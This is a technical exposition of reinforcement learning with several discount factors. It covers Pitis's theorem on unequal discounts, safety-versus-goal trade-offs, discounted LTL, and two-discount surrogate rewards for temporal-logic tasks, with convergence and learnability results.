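The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the agent faces the same table tomorrow, so it plays again each day and ends up with the worst of the four plans. Today, playing is worth 0.5 and working is worth 0.3. Seen from today, playing tomorrow is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. So on any day, the agent prefers to play that day and work the next.

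In a safety setting, "work" could be a maintenance check whose benefits last, and "play" could be skipping the check to save time. With the same numbers, the robot skips the check at every step and plans to start checking at the next step.

The problem remains with learning, even under the joint-best update. There is only one state, so every action leads to the same future, and the update compares only the immediate rewards of 0.5 and 0.3. It converges to playing forever, with a total of 1.00.

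### The step that makes the discounts equal

Pitis proves that this problem is general and doesn't depend on the particular numbers. The theorem is about preferences over futures, where a future is what happens when an agent follows some policy from some state. The theorem has four main premises.

- Expected utility. Each channel's ranking of futures, and the combined ranking, satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. These make it possible to represent each ranking by the average of a numerical value. Two of the axioms matter below. Independence means that mixing two futures with the same third future, in the same proportions, does not change which one ranks higher. Continuity means that no outcome is so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.
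- Dynamic consistency. The ranking of two policies for tomorrow is the same today as it will be tomorrow. Together with expected utility, this puts every value into the Bellman form, with a reward for the first action plus a discounted value of what follows.
- Pareto indifference. If two futures are equally good on every channel, they are equally good overall. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value must then be a weighted sum of the channel values, with the same weights in every state.
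- Unrestricted domain. The method of combination works for any channels that satisfy the first two premises, including channels that conflict and have different discounts.

A further technical condition ensures that every channel has a non-zero weight.

The proof computes one quantity in two ways. Fix a first action and compare two policies the agent could follow afterwards. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between these policies in the values of channels 1 and 2, measured tomorrow. The first action's rewards are the same in both cases and cancel. If one adds the channels today and then applies each channel's own Bellman equation, the difference in total value is

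w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.

If one instead applies the Bellman equation for the total, with its own discount γ, and then splits tomorrow's total into channels, the difference is

γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

The two expressions must agree for every pair of policies. For a pair with D₂ = 0 and D₁ ≠ 0, the equality reduces to w₁γ₁ = w₁γ, so γ₁ = γ. Similarly, a pair with D₁ = 0 and D₂ ≠ 0 gives γ₂ = γ, so the two channels must have the same discount.

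Such pairs exist because channels may conflict. Suppose channel 1 ranks three policies Π, Λ, Ω from best to worst, and channel 2 ranks them in the opposite order. Choosing between Π and Ω at random, with the right probability, is exactly as good as Λ on channel 1. A different probability matches Λ on channel 2.

In the work-and-play example, playing tomorrow and working forever after is worth 0.5 more on the play channel and 0.3 less on the work channel than working forever from tomorrow. Its total advantage is therefore 0.2 when valued tomorrow. Valued today, the play difference is discounted by 0.5 and the work difference by 0.9, so the total becomes 0.25 − 0.27 = −0.02, a change of sign that no single positive discount factor could produce.

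The theorem also covers discounts that vary with the state and action, so a state-dependent discount does not avoid it.

### Whether the premises fit safety tasks

Expected utility is standard in reinforcement learning, and Pitis points out that the usual reward model assumes even more. But strict safety requirements conflict with expected utility. If a designer refuses any chance of a violation, whatever the reward, the ranking breaks the continuity axiom. A cap on the probability of a violation breaks the independence axiom. Suppose the cap is 5 per cent, and the robot's long route, with a 5 per cent risk, ranks above waiting, which has none. Mix each of them half and half with a third option that has an 8 per cent risk. The mixture with the long route has a 6.5 per cent risk and is forbidden, while the mixture with waiting has a 4 per cent risk and is allowed, so the order reverses. Ranking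 safety above reward or capping the risk therefore avoids the theorem, but it means giving up the weighted sum.

Dynamic consistency is harder to give up, since without it the robot makes plans that it never carries out. But Pitis argues against imposing it over very long periods, because the preferences at the first step then decide everything that follows. If the steps stand for generations of people, the first generation becomes a dictator. This objection matters little for a robot with a fixed task, because the designer wants the task set at the start to hold throughout.

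Pareto indifference looks harmless, but it fails for tasks that join safety and a goal. Consider two policies that each toss a fair coin.

- Policy A on heads reaches the goal cleanly at step 10. On tails it enters a hazard at step 5 and never reaches the goal.
- Policy B on heads enters the hazard at step 5 and reaches the goal at step 10. On tails it waits for ever.

Policies A and B have the same goal return and the same hazard return for any discounts, but A satisfies ¬hazard U goal with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0. Someone who wants the formula satisfied prefers A despite the equal returns, so the theorem does not apply. This does not help the designer, because every weighted sum of the two returns is the same for A and B, whether or not the discounts are equal. The agent needs a state that records whether it has already touched a hazard.

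The unrestricted domain is the easiest premise to question, because a designer usually has one task with two particular channels and does not need a method that works for all possible channels. If those two channels never conflict, no pair of policies meets the proof's requirements. The theorem therefore shows that unequal discounts cannot be combined in general, but they may still be harmless in a given task. However, safety and progress conflict in most tasks where anyone would want separate channels, and the waiting robot example shows that two routes and the option to delay are enough to cause problems.

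Pitis raises two more doubts. The first is that Harsanyi's theorem assumes all the rankings use the same probabilities, which is reasonable for one robot in one environment but less so when separately trained networks make different predictions about the same future. The second is whether there is a correct discount that every channel ought to share, which would remove the conflict. Pitis leaves this open. For temporal-logic tasks, the natural answer is a discount of 1, because a formula such as ¬hazard U goal treats a violation at step 500 the same as one at step 5. Neither objective has a time preference, and both discounts are approximations to 1 that make learning easier. If the designer chose unequal discounts only for that reason, the task does not require the agent to respect the difference.

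### Repairing the conflict with extra state

If the discounts really do express different time preferences, Pitis shows how to keep them and still have a consistent agent. The weights must depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies the weight of channel i by

γᵢ / γ,

where γ is the discount of the combined reward. It stores one such running factor per channel as part of the state, and the reward is Markovian again on this larger state. Storing the whole history would also work, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

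With γ = 0.9 in the work-and-play example, the weight on work stays at 1, and the weight on play is multiplied by 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 at each step. At the first step, playing earns 0.5 and working earns 0.3, so the agent plays. At the second step, playing earns only 0.278, so the agent works from then on. It follows the best plan and collects the full 3.20.

With γ = 0.999, making the robot consistent multiplies the hazard weight by 0.9/0.999 = 0.901 at each step. If c = 1 at the start, the penalty falls to about 0.01 after 44 steps. The repaired robot therefore waits for 44 steps and then drives through the hazard, which was its plan under the two discounts from the start. Without the repair it waited forever, so the repair gets the robot to the goal but makes a violation certain. Giving the hazard channel the higher discount factor instead makes the goal lose weight relative to safety as the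 run goes on.

Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz had already studied sums of rewards with different discount factors in their 1994 paper *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*. They showed that in some problems, even with finitely many states and actions, every policy that ignores the time falls short of the optimum by at least a fixed amount. In the work-and-play example, a policy that plays with probability q at every step earns 3 − 2q, which is at most 3.00, while the best plan earns 3.20. They also showed that every finite problem has an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the step number and stops changing after some finite step. With constant discounts, the running factors depend only on the step number, so the extra state only tracks time.

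The policy stops changing because the weight of the channel with the lower discount factor shrinks towards zero relative to the other, until that channel can only break ties. So in the long run, unequal discount factors rank the objectives from highest factor to lowest. If the goal has a factor of 0.999 and hazards have 0.9, a robot that runs for long enough will put reaching the goal ahead of avoiding hazards. A designer who wants safety first can give hazards the higher factor, or can impose the ranking from the first step and avoid the period of drift.

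The theorem does not determine the combined discount γ. Pitis suggests several choices, such as the highest of the channel discounts, but warns against accepting one merely because it seems to work. The fading also remains a problem after the repair, and Pitis proposes two remedies for it.

One option is to reset the running factors every N steps. The work-and-play agent then plays once every N steps. For the robot, resetting every 20 steps would keep the hazard weight at or above about 14 per cent of its starting value.

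The other remedy, historical discounting, mixes the running factor with the original weight at each step, in proportions η and 1 − η. Pitis tried it on a version of work and play in which the agent's taste for play changes over the first ten steps until it prefers to play once every ten steps. With η = 1 the agent plays once and then works for ever, which ignores its new preferences but gives a value of 3.200 under the original ones. With η = 0 this original value is only 2.635. With η = 0.9 the agent plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every ten steps, for an original value of 3.105. A small departure from strict consistency therefore lets the agent follow its later preferences while losing little of the original value. These are calculated optima for one small problem, with no learning involved.

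Another approach keeps two discounts but never adds the two values, so the theorem does not apply. Yun and colleagues first train a backup policy, using the discount β, to reach a small region that they have proved safe. They then train the task policy with a separate discount. At every step, a projection layer replaces the task policy's action with the nearest action that still lets the backup policy return safely to that region. A simulated lane-keeping task and a simulated quadrotor flight had no safety violations in 10,000 test episodes each. The quadrotor's position error was 0.59 metres with the learned backup policy and 1.34 metres with a hand-designed one. The safety guarantee comes from the projection layer, which relies on a known model of the dynamics. The quadrotor's reference path deliberately leaves the safe region, and when the researchers removed the projection layer from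 the trained policy, no episode was safe.

### Discounts inside temporal logic

Discounted objectives can also be combined with logical operators instead of sums. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* attaches a discount λ to each temporal operator. If p first becomes true at step n, F p has the value λⁿ. If p first becomes false at step n, G p has the value 1 − λⁿ, the same survival probability as before. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the value from 1.

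Taking the minimum prevents a large goal value from making up for a complete loss of safety, but a policy can still trade some discounted safety for goal value. Suppose the robot can reach the goal only through a hazard, and the task is G ¬hazard and F goal with λ = 0.99 for both. Waiting forever scores 0 because the goal value is 0, and driving through at once scores close to 0 because the safety value is close to 0. The best policy waits about 69 steps and then drives through, which makes both values about 0.5. With the safety discount raised to 0.999, the best policy still drives through the hazard, but it waits about 180 steps first and its score falls to about 0.16.

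The proof that unequal discounts can require infinite memory uses three states in a row. The agent stays in the first for a random number of steps k. In the second, where p holds, it decides how long to stay. In the third, which it never leaves, q holds. The task is FG p and F q, with a discount λ₁ on the F in front of G and a larger discount λ₂ on the other two operators. If the agent stays in the second state for m steps, the value is

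min( λ₁ᵏ(1 − λ₂ᵐ), λ₂ᵏ⁺ᵐ ).

The first term grows with m and the second shrinks, so the best m is where they are about equal. Because λ₁ᵏ falls faster than λ₂ᵏ, the best m increases with k. The table gives the best m for λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 0.9, and for a shared discount of 0.9.

| Steps k in the first state | Best m, discounts 0.8 and 0.9 | Best m, discount 0.9 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
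| 10 | 13 | 7 |
| 20 | 23 | 7 |
| 50 | 55 | 7 |

With equal discounts, the factor λᵏ appears in both terms and drops out of the comparison. With unequal discounts, the agent has to remember k, which can be arbitrarily large, so no finite memory is enough. Sums need less memory. A clock that stops at a finite step is enough for them, because the faster-fading term eventually stops affecting the choice. With a minimum, the agent has to keep balancing both terms however small they become.

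The practical loss is modest because late mistakes hardly matter. After 50 steps in the first state, the best achievable value is about 0.000014. For any tolerance ε, the agent can ignore everything after log ε / log λ steps, where λ is the largest discount in the formula. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.99, this is 459 steps. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* uses this cut-off to prove that an algorithm can learn near-optimal policies for any mixture of discounts, with a guaranteed limit on the number of poor policies it outputs. But the algorithm records the whole sequence of labels up to the cut-off, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. As of 2023, it was still an open problem whether an exactly optimal policy can be computed for unequal discounts, even when the transition probabilities are known.

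When every operator has the same discount, exact solutions exist. The paper converts the formula into a reward machine, a finite automaton that reads the labels and gives a reward at each step, so that the discounted sum of rewards equals the formula's value on every run. For example, to handle "or", the machine runs the machines for the two parts side by side and tracks the gap between their totals, divided by λⁿ after n steps. Each part can still gain at most λⁿ in total, so once the scaled gap reaches 1, the part that is behind can never overtake the other and the machine drops it. This leaves only finitely many gaps to store. The method needs a shared discount so that the same factor λⁿ scales both totals. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then solve the task by maximizing a single discounted reward in the environment combined with the reward machine.

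## One reward with two discount factors for tasks that never end

Discounted LTL changes the task, because a goal at step 50 counts for less than a goal at step 5. Other methods keep the formula unchanged and put the discounting into a surrogate reward, designed so that maximising it also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. Using a single reward with a state-dependent discount avoids having to reconcile channels with different discounts.

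A patrol robot with the task G ¬hazard and GF goal must never touch a hazard and must keep returning to the goal forever.

### From a formula to an automaton

An automaton is a finite set of states with rules for moving between them as it reads the labels of a run, one label per step. A Büchi automaton marks some states as accepting and accepts a run if the run takes it through accepting states infinitely often. The patrol task needs three automaton states.

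| Current state | After "goal" | After neither label | After "hazard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under way | Arrived | Under way | Trap |
| Arrived (accepting) | Arrived | Under way | Trap |
| Trap | Trap | Trap | Trap |

A hazard moves the automaton into the trap, which has no exit and contains no accepting state. A run that touches a hazard at step 1,000,000 therefore has only finitely many accepting visits, no matter how often it reached the goal before. The Büchi condition "accept infinitely often" therefore covers both the safety and liveness objectives. For the reach-avoid task ¬hazard U goal, the automaton is the same except that it stays in the accepting state forever after reading "goal".

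In the automaton above, each label leads to exactly one next state. No Büchi automaton of that kind can recognise FG goal ("from some step on, always at the goal"), but a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) can. An LDBA has an initial part without accepting states and a deterministic second part that contains all the accepting states. It can jump from the first part to the second without reading a label. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives the automaton for FG goal. It stays in state 0 until the agent decides that it can remain at the goal from then on, and then jumps to the accepting state 1. Any later step away from the goal leads to a trap.

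When the agent jumps, it guesses about the future using only what has happened so far, but ordinary nondeterministic Büchi automata may require guesses that depend on later events. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), therefore uses limit-deterministic automata built so that the best achievable probability of acceptance equals the best achievable probability of satisfying the formula. Every LTL formula has such an automaton.

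### The product MDP

A product MDP combines the environment with the automaton. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state s and an automaton state q. An ordinary action changes s according to the environment's transition probabilities, and the automaton updates q according to the label. Each possible jump becomes an extra action that changes q but not s. The agent can observe s and track q itself, so it does not need to know the transition probabilities.

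Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the best policy on the product needs no memory. In the original environment, the same policy has a finite memory, which is the automaton state. This memory separates the two coin-tossing policies that score the same under every weighted sum of goal and hazard returns, because a hazard puts the agent in the trap, where reaching a goal earns nothing.

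The drawback is a larger state space. In one example from Bozkurt and colleagues, a robot on a grid of 20 cells has to check on a baby, return to its charger, and notify an adult if the baby wakes up, while avoiding a danger zone. The automaton for this task has 47 states, so its product with the grid has 940.

### Why one constant discount fails

An obvious reward for the product is 1 in every accepting state and 0 elsewhere, with a constant discount γ. Voloshin and colleagues show the problem with two actions. Action A leads with certainty to a cycle that accepts at every second step. Action B leads with probability α to a state that accepts at every step, and otherwise to a trap. A is worth 1/(1 − γ²) and B is worth α/(1 − γ), so the agent chooses B whenever

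α > 1/(1 + γ).

The threshold approaches 1/2, the value Voloshin and colleagues give for it, only as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.9 it is 0.526. Raising γ therefore makes the wrong choice slightly more common. Lowering γ moves the threshold towards 1, but it also reduces the weight of distant goals, and some values of α still lead to the wrong choice for any γ above 0.

The error grows when the safe policy accepts less often. If it accepts at every tenth step and γ = 0.99, the agent prefers a gamble with more than a 10.5 per cent chance of accepting at every step. With γ close to 1, the discounted return mostly measures the fraction of steps that accept, whereas the Büchi condition depends only on whether the accepting visits ever stop. Hahn and colleagues give a similar example for a task of the form G ¬b and GF g, where maximising average reward also leads to a policy that may fail, although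 another policy satisfies the task with certainty.

Hosein Hasanbeig, Alessandro Abate and Daniel Kroening introduced Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning (LCRL) in 2018. It was the first method to derive its reward from an LDBA. According to Xuan and colleagues, the early version had this flaw because it used a constant reward and a constant discount. A 2023 version uses two discounts, one of which may equal 1.

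A still earlier method, by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues in 2014, used several reward functions. It was based on Rabin automata, which have pairs of sets (B, G). A run succeeds if, for at least one pair, it visits B only finitely often and G infinitely often. Each pair had its own reward function, positive in G and negative in B, and the agent maximised one of them.

Hahn and colleagues show that this can fail even when some policy is certain to succeed. Their example is a square of four cells, with the start in one corner, a hazard in the opposite corner and a different goal in each of the other two. The agent must eventually stay in one of the goals and never enter the hazard. When it leaves a cell, it moves to the neighbour in the same row with probability p, and otherwise to the neighbour in the same column. Leaving the start once and then staying put always succeeds. But each reward function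 gives reward in only one of the goals, so an agent that lands in the other goal leaves again and risks the hazard. With p = 0.5, the agent succeeds with probability only 2/3 under either reward function.

### The two-discount reward

Bozkurt and colleagues use one reward, paid in accepting states, and two discounts:

- In an accepting state, the reward is 1 − γ_B and the discount is γ_B.
- In any other state, the reward is 0 and the discount is γ.

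The Bellman equation for a fixed policy is then

V(s) = 1 − γ_B + γ_B Σ P(s, s′) V(s′) in accepting states,

V(s) = γ Σ P(s, s′) V(s′) in all other states.

One can read this as a game that ends at random. In an accepting state, the game ends in a win with probability 1 − γ_B, and in any other state it ends in a loss with probability 1 − γ. V(s) is the probability of winning from s. A run that keeps visiting accepting states forever should win, so the game must almost never end between those visits. The game must also be unlikely to end at any particular accepting visit, because a run that accepts a few times and then fails should lose.

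The designer does not have to choose a hazard penalty. For the robot with three options, waiting and the short route are both worth 0 because neither ever leads to acceptance. The long route is worth 0.95γ⁵⁰, which is 0.945 at γ = 0.9999. The risky fourth option, which succeeds with probability 0.1, is worth about 0.1. That is less than the long route at γ = 0.9999, but it would be more at γ = 0.9.

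However, this reward gives safety no value of its own. If the only way to the goal has a 99 per cent chance of a crash, the agent takes it, because 0.01 is more than the 0 it gets for staying safe. If the goal is out of reach, safe and unsafe behaviour are both worth 0. They are also both worth 0 after the first violation, so the agent has no reason to avoid a second one. The reward has these features because it accurately represents the objective, which is the probability of satisfying the whole formula.

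### Why the value tends to the satisfaction probability

Under a fixed memoryless policy in a finite environment, a run will, with probability 1, eventually enter a set of states that it never leaves and visit every state in that set infinitely often. Such a set is called a bottom strongly connected component, or bottom component. The run satisfies the Büchi condition if its bottom component contains an accepting state, and fails otherwise. The satisfaction probability p is therefore the probability of entering an accepting bottom component. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that V tends to p by bounding the return of each kind of run.

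Take an accepting state s inside an accepting component, and suppose the run returns to s after n + 1 steps on average. Treating every state in between as non-accepting can only lower the value, so

V(s) ≥ 1 − γ_B + γ_B·γⁿ·V(s).

(If the return time is random, the average of γ raised to that time is at least γ raised to the average time, so the inequality still holds.) Solving for V(s) gives

V(s) ≥ (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B·γⁿ).

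When both discounts are close to 1, the right-hand side is about 1/(1 + nρ), where

ρ = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B).

So V(s) tends to 1 if ρ tends to 0.

A successful run must first get to such a state. If this takes m steps on average, the delay costs at most a factor of γᵐ, which tends to 1. A failing run can collect rewards only before it enters a rejecting component. If that takes m′ steps on average, then even if all of them were accepting, the run would earn at most 1 − γ_B^m′ on average, which tends to 0. Putting these together,

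γᵐ·Vmin·p ≤ V ≤ p + (1 − γ_B^m′)(1 − p),

where Vmin is the lowest value among the accepting states in accepting components. Both sides tend to p.

### The order in which the discounts approach 1

Both discounts must approach 1, but γ must do so faster, so that ρ tends to 0. For example, a run that accepts at every tenth step forever should have value 1, while a run that accepts 20 times in a row and then falls into the trap should have value 0.

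| γ_B | γ | Accepts every 10 steps for ever | Accepts 20 times, then fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.105 | 0.182 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.530 | 0.182 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.918 | 0.182 |
| 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.527 | 0.020 |
| 0.999 | 0.99999 | 0.918 | 0.020 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.011 | 0.002 |

The third column is the successful run's value, (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B·γ⁹), which should be close to 1. The fourth is the failing run's value, 1 − γ_B²⁰, which should be close to 0. With equal discounts, the failing run scores higher than the successful one. Raising γ alone moves the successful run's value toward 1, while raising γ_B alone moves both values toward 0. Raising both discounts while keeping ρ at 0.1, as between the second and fourth rows, leaves the successful run's value at about 0.53.

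This can change the agent's choice. Suppose one policy accepts at every step in 60 per cent of runs and never accepts in the rest, so its value is 0.6. Another policy is certain to accept every ten steps. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.999, the second policy is worth 0.53, so the agent prefers the first. If γ rises to 0.9999 and γ_B stays the same, the second policy is worth 0.92 and the agent prefers it.

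Bozkurt and colleagues prove that above some threshold for γ, the best policy for the reward also maximises the satisfaction probability, because there are only finitely many memoryless policies. But the threshold depends on the environment. In the example just given, with γ_B = 0.99, γ must exceed about 0.99925. If the certain policy accepted only once every 1,000 steps, γ would have to exceed 0.999993. A designer who doesn't know how long a patrol round takes can't tell whether a given γ is high enough.

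Bozkurt and colleagues set γ_B to 0.99 and γ to 0.99999. With these values, a run that accepts only once every 100 steps still scores 0.91. In one task, a robot had to settle in either of two kinds of safe cell without entering an unsafe one, and it slipped sideways on 20 per cent of its moves. From one corner, the shortest way carried a 20 per cent risk of entering an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes of Q-learning, the robot had learned a longer way that avoids unsafe cells with probability 1. The estimated probabilities were least accurate in two cells where a single move determined success or failure, because the return from there was either 1 or 0. The product had only 80 states, so the experiment confirms the theory but shows little about how the method scales.

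### Discounting only when the agent earns a reward

The game in which non-accepting states can end the run with a loss has a simpler version, in which only accepting states can end it. This amounts to setting γ = 1. Hahn and colleagues reached it by another route in 2018. They added a target state to the product and made every accepting transition lead there with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is a number just below 1. The agent then maximises the probability of reaching the target. For a policy that satisfies the task with probability p, the probability of reaching the target lies between p and

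p + (1 − ζ)f,

where f is the average number of accepting transitions before the run settles in a bottom component. A long gap between accepting visits costs nothing. If f is at most 20 and the best policy beats every other by at least 0.05, any ζ above 0.9975 gives the right policy. If some policy satisfies the task with certainty, any ζ works in theory.

In practice, ζ still matters for such tasks. Hahn and colleagues tested Q-learning on a model with two chains of states. The first chain accepts at every step but ends in a component that never accepts, while the second accepts only at the end but then keeps accepting forever. With a low ζ, a run on the first chain is so likely to reach the target early that Q-learning rated the two chains equally good. As ζ rose, the learner began to pick the correct chain reliably, but its estimate for the wrong chain reached the true value of 0 only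 at ζ = 0.9999.

A high ζ delays the reward. At ζ = 0.99, an agent needs about 100 accepting transitions on average to reach the target. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, solve this by giving a reward of 1 at every accepting transition until the run ends. The expected total is the probability of reaching the target divided by 1 − ζ, so the ranking of policies does not change. It also equals a discounted sum in which the first accepting transition gives 1, the next ζ, the next ζ² and so on, with no discount for time. Hahn and colleagues summarise the rule as "discount whenever you have earned a reward", and point out that it needs one parameter, while the method of Bozkurt and colleagues needs two that depend on each other.

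Voloshin and colleagues call the same idea eventual discounting. They multiply by γ after each visit to an accepting state and by 1 after any other step, so γ here plays the role of γ_B. In their two-action example, A is now worth 1/(1 − γ) and B is worth α/(1 − γ), so the agent picks A for every α below 1. They also bound the error for a fixed discount. The satisfaction probability of the policy that maximises the reward falls short of the best possible by at most

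2 log(1/γ) × O,

where O is the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes on its failing runs. With O = 20, this is 0.40 at γ = 0.99 and 0.04 at γ = 0.999. (The value never understates the satisfaction probability, so the factor of 2 can in fact be dropped.)

The bound does not depend on how long the task takes, but it is useful only if O is finite, and O may be infinite for randomised policies. For example, suppose that in some accepting state the agent can either stay or step into a trap. A policy that steps into the trap with probability 0.001 at each step eventually fails with probability 1, but it first makes 1,000 accepting visits on average, and this average grows without limit as the probability of stepping into the trap approaches zero. O is finite for deterministic memoryless policies on the product, but the designer still has to know its value to choose γ.

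All these rewards are sparse because the agent receives nothing until the automaton first accepts. Voloshin and colleagues address this by reusing each real step. The environment's next state does not depend on the automaton, and the agent knows the automaton completely. After one real step from s to s′, the agent can therefore compute what would have happened from every automaton state and learn from all these transitions. With the nursery robot's 47-state automaton, one real step would give up to 47 training examples.

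### What can go wrong when γ is exactly 1

Setting γ to 1 removes one source of error but can cost the Bellman equation its unique solution. In Xuan and colleagues' three-state example, action α leads from s₁ to s₂, which is accepting and loops back to itself. Action β leads to s₃, which is not accepting and also loops back to itself. The equations are

V(s₂) = 1 − γ_B + γ_B V(s₂) and V(s₃) = V(s₃).

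The first equation has only one solution, V(s₂) = 1. Any number solves the second. If the learner starts with V(s₃) = 2, no update changes it, and the agent chooses β, which never satisfies the task. With γ = 0.9999, the false value would shrink, but it would need about 6,900 full updates to fall below 1.

Xuan and colleagues prove that, at γ = 1, the true value function is the only solution that equals 0 throughout every rejecting bottom component. The designer can identify the trap from the automaton and fix its value at 0. Other rejecting components come from the environment, such as a pit the robot cannot climb out of, and a learner that does not know the transitions cannot list them in advance. A table of values that starts at 0 everywhere still meets the condition, because rejecting components never give a reward. Starting with high values, a common way to encourage exploration, violates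 it. A neural network is not guaranteed to meet it either, because training on one state shifts its estimates for others.

An agent that knows the correct values can still follow a bad policy. Hahn and colleagues describe a product with one state and two actions, where the first action gives an accepting transition and the second a non-accepting one. Both actions have value 1, because the agent can always accept later, but an agent that always chooses the second never accepts. Their software therefore chooses at random among the actions with the highest value. Setting γ just below 1 also breaks the tie correctly, since the second action then has value γ. But at γ = 0.9999 the difference is only 0.0001, and the errors in a learned value function can easily be larger.

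Uniqueness also does not guarantee that repeated updates reach the solution, because a single update at γ = 1 need not shrink the error. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, prove that a sequence of updates does. Let n′ be the number of non-accepting states outside rejecting components, and let ε be the smallest non-zero transition probability. From each of these states, the run reaches an accepting state within n′ steps with probability at least ε^n′, and the discount γ_B applies there. Starting from 0, every n′ + 1 updates therefore multiply the bound on the error by

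1 − (1 − γ_B)ε^n′.

For a deterministic loop that accepts every ten steps, n′ = 9 and ε = 1. With γ_B = 0.99, the bound falls by 1 per cent every ten updates and halves after 690. But with n′ = 10 and ε = 0.1, halving the bound takes more than seven trillion updates. Actual convergence may be much faster, but the guarantee is of no practical use in this case. Xuan and Wang also assume a fixed policy and known transition probabilities, so their result does not cover Q-learning.

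### Several discounts in the limit

Discounts that approach 1 at different speeds apply to more than the Büchi condition. Hugo Gimbert and Wiesław Zielonka studied them in *Limits of Multi-Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2007) for a class of objectives that includes long-run average reward and parity conditions. A parity condition assigns each state a whole number called its priority. In one common version, a run succeeds if the highest priority it visits infinitely often is odd. The Büchi condition is the case where accepting states have priority 1 and all others have priority 0.

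The game that ends at random shows why the discount factors must approach 1 at different speeds. Each priority k has its own discount γₖ, so the game ends with probability 1 − γₖ at each visit to a state with priority k. The agent wins if that priority is odd and loses if it is even. Suppose a run visits priority 2 once every 100 steps and priority 1 the rest of the time. It should lose, because 2 is the highest recurring priority. In each round of 100 steps, the agent loses with probability 1 − γ₂ and wins with probability roughly 99(1 − γ₁). A loss is much more likely than a win only if 1 − γ₁ is much smaller than (1 − γ₂)/99. To cover rounds of any length, the ratio of 1 − γ₁ to 1 − γ₂ must tend to 0, which for two priorities is Bozkurt and colleagues' condition on ρ.

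Gimbert and Zielonka proved that, for their whole class, the values with several discounts converge to the value of the original objective, and that some optimal policy is deterministic and memoryless. One reward with two discounts is therefore a sound way to express a temporal-logic task in the limit. The result does not determine how close to 1 the discounts must be in a particular environment.

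### A limit on what any algorithm can learn

The missing threshold for γ reflects a limit on every learning algorithm. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) ask when an algorithm can give a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, such an algorithm must output a policy within ε of the best satisfaction probability, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs must depend only on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions. They prove this is possible exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies the formula. "Reach the goal within 50 steps" meets this condition, but F goal, G ¬hazard and the patrol task do not. Alur and colleagues had independently proved a weaker version of the theorem.

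The argument uses two environments. In both, the agent starts in state g and has two actions, and either action keeps it in g with probability 1 − p. In the first environment, one action leads to the goal h with probability p, and the other leads to a dead end q with probability p. The second environment swaps the actions. Until the agent has seen an exit from g, it can only guess which action is right, and a wrong guess lowers the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0. The probability that it sees an exit within N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 0.001 for a million steps and p equal to one in a billion. For any fixed N, a small enough p makes this probability arbitrarily small. The same pair of environments works for the safety task G ¬q.

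This result also applies to the surrogate reward. With γ = 0.9999 and p equal to one in a billion, the right action in g has a discounted value of about 0.00001 and the wrong one has a value of 0. An agent that guesses wrong is therefore within about 0.00001 of the best discounted value, but its probability of satisfying the formula is 0 instead of 1. A learning guarantee for the discounted reward applies to the formula only if γ is high enough for the environment. Yang and colleagues therefore classify the rewards of Bozkurt and of Hahn as relaxed objectives that match LTL only in a limit that no algorithm reaches.

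Extra knowledge about the environment can restore a guarantee. If the designer knows that p is at least 0.001, about 4,600 steps are enough to see an exit with probability 0.99. The designer could also put a deadline on the task, or accept a confidence interval for the satisfaction probability that may be too wide to be useful.

### Average reward without resets

The methods above usually learn in episodes, which means that someone resets the robot after a failure or a time limit. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, published in final form in March 2026, aim to learn patrol-like tasks in one uninterrupted run. They replace the discounted sum with the average reward per step. Their learning algorithm, Differential Q-learning, keeps an estimate r̄ of the best average reward and computes, after each step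 with reward r,

d = r − r̄ + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

It then moves Q(s, a) and r̄ slightly in the direction of d. The method uses no discount, so there is no threshold to guess. The convergence proof instead assumes that the environment is communicating, meaning that from every state, some policy can reach every other state.

That assumption also removes the earlier objection to average reward. In Voloshin and colleagues' example, the gamble had a higher average reward than the safe policy because its successful runs accepted twice as often, which outweighed the runs that ended in a trap with an average of 0. A communicating product has no traps, and its best average reward is the same from every state. If accepting transitions earn 1, all others earn 0 and the task is achievable, that best average is above 0. A memoryless policy that achieves it from every state cannot have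 a rejecting bottom component, because its average there would be 0. Such a policy therefore satisfies the Büchi condition with probability 1.

The product may not be communicating even when the environment is, because an LDBA can jump from its initial part to its accepting part but never back, and a trap has no exit. Kazemi and colleagues modify the automaton so that the product stays communicating, and they also extend the method to environments with some states that every policy eventually leaves permanently. In their tests, the method reliably found optimal policies without resets, including on tasks where earlier methods failed because the product was not communicating. When resets were allowed, its training time was competitive with that of the earlier methods. Another version maximises a second average reward among the policies that satisfy the task.

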